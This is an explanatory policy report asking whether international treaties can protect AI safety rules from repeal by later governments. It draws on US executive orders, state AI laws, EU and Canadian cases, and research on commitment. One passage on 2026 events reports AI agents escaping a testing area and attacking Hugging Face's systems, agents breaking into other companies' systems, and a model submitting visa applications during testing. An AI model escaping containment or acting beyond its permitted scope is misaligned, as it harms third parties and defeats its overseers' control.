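# Can International Commitments Protect AI Safety Rules from Later Governments?

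## What protecting AI safety rules by treaty would mean

AI safety rules are legal requirements for AI developers, meant to prevent serious harm such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or systems that escape their operators' control. Most of these rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules are recent and political parties disagree about them, so a government that adopts one has to consider that a successor may want to repeal it. In the best-known case, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his predecessor's main order on AI, in January 2025.

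A *reversal* is a later government's repeal, suspension, delay or non-enforcement of a rule it inherited. *Lock-in* means making a policy harder for later governments to undo, and a treaty is one way to attempt it. If a state has promised other states that it will keep a rule, its next government inherits both the rule and the promise. Most of the evidence on whether such promises change what later governments do comes from older fields such as human rights, investment, trade, climate and arms control, because AI treaties are too new to have produced much.

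### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the clearest examples of AI safety rules. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that they cover any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold now under review. Under the legal text, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, developers must test their models adversarially, which means trying to make them misbehave, and must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

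American states have leaned towards disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, then still bills, shared a core requirement that major developers publish their safety and security protocols. Both have since become law.

Limits on training itself go further, and in the United States they are still only a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let a federal body limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, or limit the inputs to their development. The Act is one of three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, none of which had become law as of early December 2026.

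### Legal forms, from easiest to hardest to undo

A rule's content is separate from its legal form, as testing before release shows. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Both provide for a government check before release, but the next president could cancel the order without Congress and would need Congress to repeal the statute.

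Arrangements with no legal force offer the weakest protection. On 29 September 2026, the White House unveiled an industry accord alongside a new executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a later administration would have nothing to repeal and could simply stop asking companies to keep them.

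Executive orders carry legal force, but a president can generally revoke those of earlier presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through four presidents. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of the new president taking office. Agency guidance, which explains how officials interpret the law, is about as easy to withdraw.

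Agency rules are harder to undo. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the US statute on how agencies make rules, repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) lists them: the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, considers them and publishes a final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. Opponents can then challenge the repeal in court. However, Congress can use a fast-track vote, with the president's signature, to strike down rules finished in the last months of an outgoing administration. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same".

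On paper, this procedure takes a new government many months, but in practice it has recently taken less time. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that agencies skipped public comment for about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Agencies often claimed an exception for "good cause", which courts have traditionally reserved for emergencies. Many of these actions took legal effect before any court could review them, so even an unlawful repeal can temporarily give companies the relief they wanted.

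A president cannot repeal a statute alone. Repeal requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Even without repeal, an administration can decline to enforce a statute, and Congress can deny an agency the money to enforce its rules. A president cannot directly undo state statutes such as SB 53, but Congress could override them, and in 2025 it considered barring most state AI laws. In Britain, statutes offer less additional protection over lesser rules, because a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can repeal them largely on its own.

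An EU regulation is the hardest of these forms for any one government to undo. It applies directly in every member state, and changing it normally takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member governments. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act in 2025. He had no power to order one, and a Swedish election would not repeal the Act, so for Sweden it is already a case of international lock-in. The Act gives much less protection when many governments change their minds together.

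### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In US law, the word covers only agreements that two thirds of the Senate approve. Those that a president concludes without that vote are called executive agreements. Both kinds can create binding US obligations to other countries.

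States consent to most important treaties in stages. A representative first signs the text, which usually does not yet bind the state to carry it out. Signing only obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the time between signing and ratifying allows governments to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. The treaty must also enter into force, which for agreements among many countries commonly happens once a fixed number have ratified. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, but signing alone did not make it a party.

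Once a treaty is in force for a state, three rules of the Vienna Convention matter for lock-in. The state must perform the treaty in good faith. It may not use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. It can leave only in ways the treaty or the Convention allows. The treaty binds the state, so a change of government does not end the obligation.

A *political commitment* is a declaration or pledge between governments that creates no legal obligation. Whether an agreement is a treaty or a political commitment depends on whether the parties intended to create legal duties, not on its title. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not mean to be bound, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

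Much of AI diplomacy so far has produced political commitments, which have proved easy to drop. In 2023 the Group of Seven, a club of large democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that included tests for biological threats. Kraus found that the group's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". No government had to withdraw from an agreement to make this change. Kraus names the change of US administration as a major cause, but not the only one, since France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Under a ratified treaty, governments would at least have had to choose openly between complying with it, withdrawing from it and breaching it.

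### Two reasons to make a treaty

States usually make treaties to influence how other states behave. One country limits its missiles because another does the same. Most discussion of AI treaties is about agreements of this kind, and much of it is pessimistic. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential models.

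A treaty can also bind a government's own successors. Outgoing leaders have long tried to do this by domestic means. The Congressional Research Service (2016) mentions the suspicion that a president who has lost an election might use his last months to "tie his successor's hands". An international obligation is a more elaborate way to attempt the same thing, and a government might use one to try to make its AI safety rules outlast it.

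Chatham House's point about regulating at home is a fair objection if the aim is to restrain China. It has less force if the aim is to make rules last, because a rule that one administration can adopt alone may be one that the next can drop alone. A treaty also doesn't need every AI power to join to make repeal awkward in Washington or London. A dozen like-minded countries might be enough, if breaking a commitment to them had consequences. The two aims overlap, since a government has more reason to keep a promise when its rivals are keeping theirs, but a treaty could achieve one without the other.

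### Four possible results

When a new government sets out to undo a rule that a treaty supports, one of four things can happen.

| Result | What happens to the rule | What the treaty contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | It stays in force and officials go on enforcing it | Without the treaty, the government would have repealed it |
| Delay | It falls, but later than domestic procedure alone would allow | Extra time |
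| Price | It falls, and the state pays for that abroad or in court | A cost beyond the domestic cost of repeal |
| No difference | It falls as fast and as cheaply as it would have anyway, or stays for unrelated reasons | Nothing |

Delay and price can occur together. A rule that stays on the books while officials ignore it has not survived.

Cases are hard to score because it is hard to know what would have happened without the treaty. Governments tend to join treaties that require what they already intend to do, so a rule may survive an election only because both parties support it. Such a case belongs under "no difference", because crediting the treaty would mistake a selection effect for the treaty's own effect. The opposite error is to overlook a treaty that works by deterring ministers from even proposing repeal, since it leaves no dispute to study.

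### An invented rule in its first week

Suppose a US agency requires developers to give each frontier model to government testers 60 days before release. A new president then takes office on 20 January after promising to scrap the rule within a week.

Without a treaty, how quickly a new president can remove the requirement depends mostly on its legal form. If it rests on an executive order alone, the president can revoke it by the evening of the 20th. If it is an agency rule, the lawful route is to propose repeal and take comments, which might take nine months. Meanwhile, the president could tell the agency not to enforce the rule. The agency could also claim good cause and issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. Interim rules can last a long time. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study which found that agencies never finalized about 60% of those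 issued since the early 1990s. If the requirement is a statute, the president needs Congress to repeal it, so the promise to remove it within a week will probably fail.

Suppose the United States and eleven other countries have ratified a treaty, now in force, that obliges each of them to keep a testing rule of this kind. Any party may leave on twelve months' notice. The president could still repeal the American rule as before. The Vienna Convention would not cancel the repeal, but it would make it a breach of the United States' obligations to the other eleven countries. American law would determine whether an American court would block the repeal.

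A president who wants to stay within the treaty gives notice of withdrawal in the first week and keeps the rule until the notice period ends the following January. The domestic repeal process can run at the same time, so the delay the treaty adds depends on the rule's domestic form. An executive order that would have lasted a day lasts a year, and an agency rule that would have taken nine months to repeal lasts three months longer. A statute that Congress would have needed eighteen months to repeal lasts no longer than it would have without the treaty. A notice period therefore adds the most time to the rules that are easiest to repeal domestically, provided the government honors it.

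A president in a hurry could repeal the rule at once, breaking the treaty. If the other parties impose trade penalties or a tribunal awards compensation, the repeal costs the country money. If they only protest, the treaty may have made no difference. The rule survives if a domestic court enforces the treaty, or if the expected losses persuade the president to abandon the promised repeal.

A treaty might even weaken a domestic protection. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a "foreign affairs function" from its public comment requirement, and an agency repealing a rule backed by a treaty could try to claim that exemption. The argument might well fail, since in 2026 a federal court in Washington rejected a broad reading of the exemption in an immigration case. The government has appealed that ruling.

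The outcome also depends on how far the previous government got in joining the treaty. If it had signed but left office before ratifying, the new president could announce in the first week that the United States did not intend to join. That would end the limited duty created by signing and leave the testing rule with only the protection of its domestic legal form.

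## How AI safety rules have been reversed since 2025

In January 2025 the main US safety requirements for AI developers came from an executive order, which President Trump revoked on the day he took office. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States had signed but not ratified, was not yet in force for any country and had no visible effect on the revocation. Since then Colorado has replaced its AI law with a narrower one, and Canada and the European Union have each dropped a major proposal. California's frontier AI law has survived, and the Trump administration has started asking developers for early access to their most capable models.

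### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its text assigned work to federal agencies (Federal Register, 2023), but Section 4.2 dealt with companies. It required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security.

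The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held each model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model) and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of adversarial tests, known as red-teaming. Until the government wrote guidance for these tests, the reports had to cover any that a company had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, or a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose this information but did not give the government power to block a release.

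The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster with that capacity, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

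Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. If it had, the next administration would have had to repeal the rule separately.

### The revocation and what outlived it

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked 78 executive actions in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). One was Executive Order 14110, whose reporting duties had lasted less than fifteen months. It was listed near the end, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

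Some of what agencies had done under the order survived its revocation. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind the ones that conflicted with a new policy of American AI "dominance". Where lawful repeal would take time, agencies were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime, so companies could get relief before the formal repeal (Federal Register, 2025).

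Several parts of Biden's AI policy survived in altered form. The order called for changes to two White House memos on how agencies use and buy AI, but the April 2025 replacements still required agencies to test high-impact systems before using them. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after Biden's order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The draft SAFE AI Act would have CAISI set limits on capability growth. The White House also told Congress that a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015 and amended by Biden's order, remained in effect.

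The part that bound private developers disappeared in a day. The parts that guided the government's own conduct, or had become an institution with staff, proved easier to adapt than to abolish.

### Washington against the states

With the federal duties gone, state laws became the main source of binding rules for American developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the ban.

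The margin overstates how many senators wanted to protect state rules. The vote came after a compromise between two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, collapsed, and Cruz voted to remove the ban even though he had championed it. The vote also did nothing to prevent another attempt to pass a ban.

Trump made one by executive order on 11 December 2025. Executive Order 14365, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), worked through several channels:

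- The Justice Department had 30 days to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws while it received the money.
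- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) noted that state laws stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. But the order could make them expensive to keep, and the proposed grant conditions would have paid states not to enforce them.

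#### Colorado gives way

The order named one state law as an example, Colorado's AI Act of May 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called it the broadest state measure on how businesses use AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The Act mainly targeted discrimination, so it is a safety rule only in a loose sense, but it shows federal pressure on a state AI law.

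In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law before it took effect. The Justice Department joined on 24 April, arguing among other things that the law's disclosure requirements compelled speech. The task force had existed since 9 January, and according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, joining the suit was its first visible action. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge approved an order requested by both xAI and Colorado's attorney general. The order postponed the main dispute until after the state had written its detailed rules or passed a replacement law, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

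Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May, 20 days after the Justice Department's complaint. The new law dropped the required risk-management programs and annual impact assessments, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Yellow Scene, a Colorado magazine, gave the example of a company that uses AI to refuse a loan. The old law would have required the company to have internal processes to catch discriminatory patterns before they reached customers. The replacement instead requires it to tell the customer about the AI's role afterwards, with no duty to audit the system.

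Colorado's politicians had been uneasy about the law from the start. Governor Polis had signed the original with reservations, and its start date had already been delayed before the Justice Department's lawsuit. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* reports two delays in all, and the replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way. Colorado replaced the law under the same governor, which shows that a statute can be undone without a change of government.

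#### California and New York hold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has fared better. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state, protects employees who raise concerns, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* reports that SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, California also became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

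The laws' content may partly explain the difference from Colorado. SB 53 covers a few very large companies, several of which already published safety protocols voluntarily. Colorado's law reached ordinary employers and lenders, who had more to change and more reason to object. SB 53 was still exposed to the December order, which singled out laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment.

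### Federal scrutiny returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The government can have early access to these models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners.

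The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as the Trump administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. Trump signed it sixteen months after revoking Biden's order. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had invited leading AI executives in late May as it prepared to sign a nearly identical draft, then abruptly postponed the signing.

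The two orders differ in ways that matter to a developer:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Mandatory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| What the government gets | Information, including the company's own test results | Access to the model itself |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of training computation | Those with advanced cyber capabilities |
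| Dangers covered | Cyberattack, biological weapons, self-replication and others | Mainly cyberattack |

The 2026 order lets officials examine fewer dangers more closely, and only if the company agrees. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Political pressure grew over the summer. In July, according to The News International, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing area and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 73% of respondents worried AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times reported these figures in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data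 centre expansion* (2026), five weeks before the midterm elections.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, including work to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". An outside auditor would check whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would review the findings. The accord lists no penalties but suggests that it might make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day not to limit AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

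Within two weeks there was another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

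In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and publish a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

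In under two years, an administration that had scrapped reporting duties on its first day was asking companies for model access, audits and incident reports, although no treaty required it to. Incidents, polls and an approaching election appear to have been the main causes from July onwards, but they cannot explain the June order, which came first. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* links that order to growing concern about the technology's rapid spread and its safety.

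However, events are an unreliable substitute for a lasting rule. They restored scrutiny only after a long gap, and that scrutiny was voluntary. If the United States had belonged to a treaty that required the reporting duties Biden imposed and allowed withdrawal on twelve months' notice, a government that honored the notice period would have kept those duties until January 2026, covering about three quarters of the gap before the June order.

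### The bills in Congress

Only a statute would give the new federal scrutiny a firmer legal basis, and Congress has been slow to pass one. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Positions on state AI regulation have changed a lot since mid-2025, when the House voted to suspend most state AI laws for a decade. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the bill's aim as uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulation. By 4 December, Trahan had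 a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues found that neither this version nor the other two serious frontier bills, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would override stronger state laws.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organizations. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help the bills pass, but Trump could still veto them, and SAFE AI has only one Republican backer so far.

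SAFE AI's timetable also leaves it open to reversal. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those parts would take effect in January 2029, the month his successor takes office. A hostile new administration would then face rules that companies had not yet had to follow and officials had never enforced.

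### Canada and the European Union

Canada's proposed AI law lapsed without being voted down. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. Canada signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in February, five weeks after the bill lapsed. In June, Evan Solomon, AI minister under Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

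The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and formally withdrew it that October. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the directive and when it withdrew it. People harmed by AI can still seek compensation under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The EU also postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026.

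Neither proposal had become law, so dropping them was not strictly a reversal, but it shows that rules are easiest to abandon before they are enacted. A treaty could have made a difference only if it had obliged Canada to adopt such rules, not just to keep existing ones.

### The untested treaty

The Council of Europe's convention was the only binding AI treaty in prospect during the first reversals, and it was not in force when Trump revoked Biden's order, when Canada's bill lapsed or when the Commission announced its withdrawal. The declarations from AI summits were political commitments. Because no government had to break or leave a binding AI treaty, these cases cannot show that treaties fail to protect AI rules. They also don't show that treaties do protect them, since California's law has survived without one.

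These reversals are better evidence about how a rule's domestic legal form affects its durability than about the effect of treaties, and even the link to legal form is loose. The new president revoked the executive order on his first day in office. State statutes lasted longer, but Colorado's was reversed before it had applied to anyone. Evidence on how governments behave when a treaty restricts them from reversing a rule has to come from other fields.

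| Measure | Legal form | Outcome by early December 2026 | Who acted, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Revoked | President Trump, on his first day |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | Replaced by a narrower law | State legislature and governor, two years after passage and 20 days after the Justice Department sued |
| California SB 53 | State statute | In effect since January 2026 | Senate struck a proposed ban on state AI laws before it passed |
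| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No repeal |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Bill | Lapsed | Prime minister ended the session, two and a half years after introduction |
| EU AI liability directive | Proposal | Withdrawn | European Commission, three years after proposing it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Executive order, voluntary for companies | In effect | No repeal |
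| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | First deadlines on 31 December | No repeal |

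## Why a government would bind its successors

A government that expects a hostile successor may accept limits on its own freedom so that they will also bind that successor. The idea grew out of an older problem in economics, that a government cannot trust even itself to keep its promises.

### Plans that governments later regret

In *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described *time inconsistency*. A government's best plan can become a bad one by the time it has to be carried out, even if nothing unexpected has happened and the government's aims are the same. A standard example is taxes on capital, which *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) takes from a 1980 paper by Fischer. A government promises low taxes to encourage investment. Once companies have built their factories, it can raise the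 tax without losing the factories, so it is tempted to break the promise. Investors who foresee this build less. The government would do better if it could make the promise hard to break.

AI safety rules can create the same problem. Ministers may sincerely plan to hold back any model that fails a safety test. But if a leading domestic company's model fails when a foreign rival is weeks from releasing its own, they may prefer to waive the test. Companies that expect a waiver have less reason to spend money on passing.

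Elections can cause time inconsistency even if no politician's preferences change. In Harstad and Kessler's model, each party values public money more when it controls the spending. Protecting the environment costs money now and brings benefits later, so the party in office prefers to postpone the expense and hopes that later governments will pay it, but those governments postpone it too. The problem gets worse when power changes hands more often and when the parties disagree more about spending.

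A treaty can commit later governments to pay, and this gives countries an extra reason to join one. In standard models of environmental treaties, each country is tempted to stay out and enjoy the others' efforts, so no more than three join. Harstad and Kessler find that the largest stable membership is instead

2 + √(1 + (1 − β²) / r²)

β measures a government's bias towards the present. It equals 1 when there is no bias, and at 0.8 a government gives everything after the current period 80% of its normal weight. r is the harm that a country's pollution does in each other country, as a fraction of the harm it does at home. If β is 0.8 and r is one tenth, up to eight countries will join. If the harm abroad equals the harm at home, the limit is again three. The formula assumes that members comply.

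A government is most likely to join an international agreement to bind its successors when the rules mainly protect its own country. AI safety rules also protect other countries. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm people anywhere, so much of the benefit of one country's rules goes to foreigners.

### Fear of the next government

In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik used a similar idea to explain why European states created a human rights court after the Second World War. These states seemed to gain little by letting foreign judges review how they treated their own citizens. Moravcsik argued that some democratic governments had recently replaced a dictatorship and feared it might return. A new dictator would find it harder to control a court outside the country than one at home.

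The theory predicts that new and unstable democracies will be the most eager for outside enforcement. Old democracies would give up some freedom of action for protection they hardly need, and dictators do not want to protect liberal rights.

Moravcsik tested this against archives from the negotiation of the European Convention on Human Rights, which opened for ratification in 1950. He sorted seventeen countries by how long they had been democratic:

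| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Established democracies | Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| New democracies | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany |
| Semi-democracies and dictatorships | Greece, Portugal, Spain, Turkey |

The negotiators disagreed about whether every member would have to accept the court's authority and whether individuals could bring complaints against their own governments. Most of the early support for both provisions came from new democracies. Most established democracies opposed binding enforcement, as did the least democratic states. Beth Simmons recounts in *Why Commit?* that Moravcsik found a similar alliance in the talks on the United Nations' main treaty on civil and political rights, where Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran in opposing compulsory enforcement.

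Moravcsik argued that Britain resisted human rights commitments in Europe because of its unusual political institutions. British officials worried about Parliament's authority and about interference with the common law, which judges develop case by case. Simmons finds that countries with British-style legal systems were generally slower to commit to human rights treaties, so she thinks Britain's resistance was less unusual than Moravcsik suggested.

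Governments' behavior after the negotiations fits the theory less well. The convention left acceptance of the court optional until 1998. Hill points out in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* that two early supporters of compulsory authority were slow to accept it, Italy in 1973 and France in 1974. Britain accepted it in 1966, and Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, all established democracies, had done so by 1958. Moravcsik's evidence therefore explains which governments argued for a strong court better than it explains which ones accepted its authority.

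### Tests of the theory

Simmons tested the theory on a much larger group of countries, using six UN human rights treaties. For the treaty on civil and political rights, she scored how fully each country had committed to it each year from 1976. The scale ran from no action, through signing and ratifying, to optional steps such as letting individuals complain to a UN committee.

Countries that had been democratic since the First World War went even further than unstable democracies, and the statistical association was nearly four times as strong for them. If Moravcsik's explanation applied everywhere, unstable democracies would have gone furthest. Simmons also tested how much a country's level of democracy had swung since 1945 and how much it had improved over the previous five years, and found no detectable effect of either. Among the other five treaties, only the one against torture fitted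 the theory, and only narrowly. A country's commitments tended to follow those of its neighbors, and left-wing governments committed more than others.

These results may depend on which treaties Simmons studied. The UN committees cannot issue binding rulings, so a government that wanted to restrain its successors had little to gain from them. Hill compared the same UN treaty with the European and Inter-American human rights courts, which enforce nearly identical rights. Countries with middling levels of democracy were the most likely to accept the courts, as Moravcsik's theory predicts, but Hill found no such pattern for the UN treaty. Undemocratic states such as the Soviet Union and communist Poland also ratified it.

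The pattern is clearest in Latin America, where some countries accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction soon after military rule ended. Uruguay did so about seven weeks after an elected president took office, following some twelve years of military rule. Chile's first elected government after Augusto Pinochet did so after five months. The European evidence is less clear, partly because Europe began making its human rights court compulsory in the 1990s, just as many former communist countries were joining the Council of Europe.

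The two studies together suggest that governments use treaties to protect democracy mainly when an outside body can rule against them. But the pattern does not show whom a new government wants to bind. It may want to bind its successors because it fears them, or it may want to bind itself to convince its citizens that it will behave well.

*Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) comes closer to separating these motives. The court can prosecute national leaders for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when their own countries fail to do so. Simmons and Danner argue that a government emerging from a civil war might join to persuade its opponents that it will not commit atrocities. A government with weak courts at home would gain the most, because its opponents have no other reason to believe it.

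They compared how quickly 189 countries ratified the court's treaty between 1998 and 2007. Non-democracies that had a civil war in the 1990s ratified at nearly three times the rate of those that had not. Democracies with a recent civil war ratified at little more than a third of the rate of non-democracies without one, perhaps because they could already hold their leaders to account at home. Democracies without a recent civil war ratified fastest, but they had little reason to expect prosecution.

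Simmons and Danner also checked whether governments joined to restrain later ones. If so, countries with unstable or changing political systems should have ratified especially quickly after a civil war, but they did not. The governments with the most to lose seem to have been making a promise about their own conduct, which happened to bind their successors too.

None of these studies tests the situation that AI safety rules face in most democracies, where one elected party replaces another. Simmons came closest by asking whether left-wing governments joined human rights treaties to bind conservative successors. Her data could not answer the question, but the Scandinavian countries, which had made the strongest commitments, had been under stable left-leaning governments for at least a generation. A party that loses an ordinary election also has less to fear than one facing a dictatorship,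 since it may return to office and restore the rule itself. The evidence for deliberate lock-in is strongest for new democracies joining powerful courts, which gives little reason to assume the same motive in a government worried about its AI rules.

### When signing is worthwhile

A simple model shows what such a government would have to weigh. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

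Suppose a successor would gain *g* from repealing an AI safety rule, such as political support or faster growth in the AI industry. Repeal also brings a domestic loss, *d*, such as time in Congress or goodwill among voters. A treaty adds a further loss, *e*, from exiting it. The successor keeps the rule if *g* is less than *d*, or less than *d + e* if there is a treaty.

The government now in office does not know how hostile its successor will be. Let F(x) be the chance that *g* is less than x. Without a treaty the rule survives with probability F(d), and with one it survives with probability F(d + e). The government signs if

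p × v × [F(d + e) − F(d)] > s

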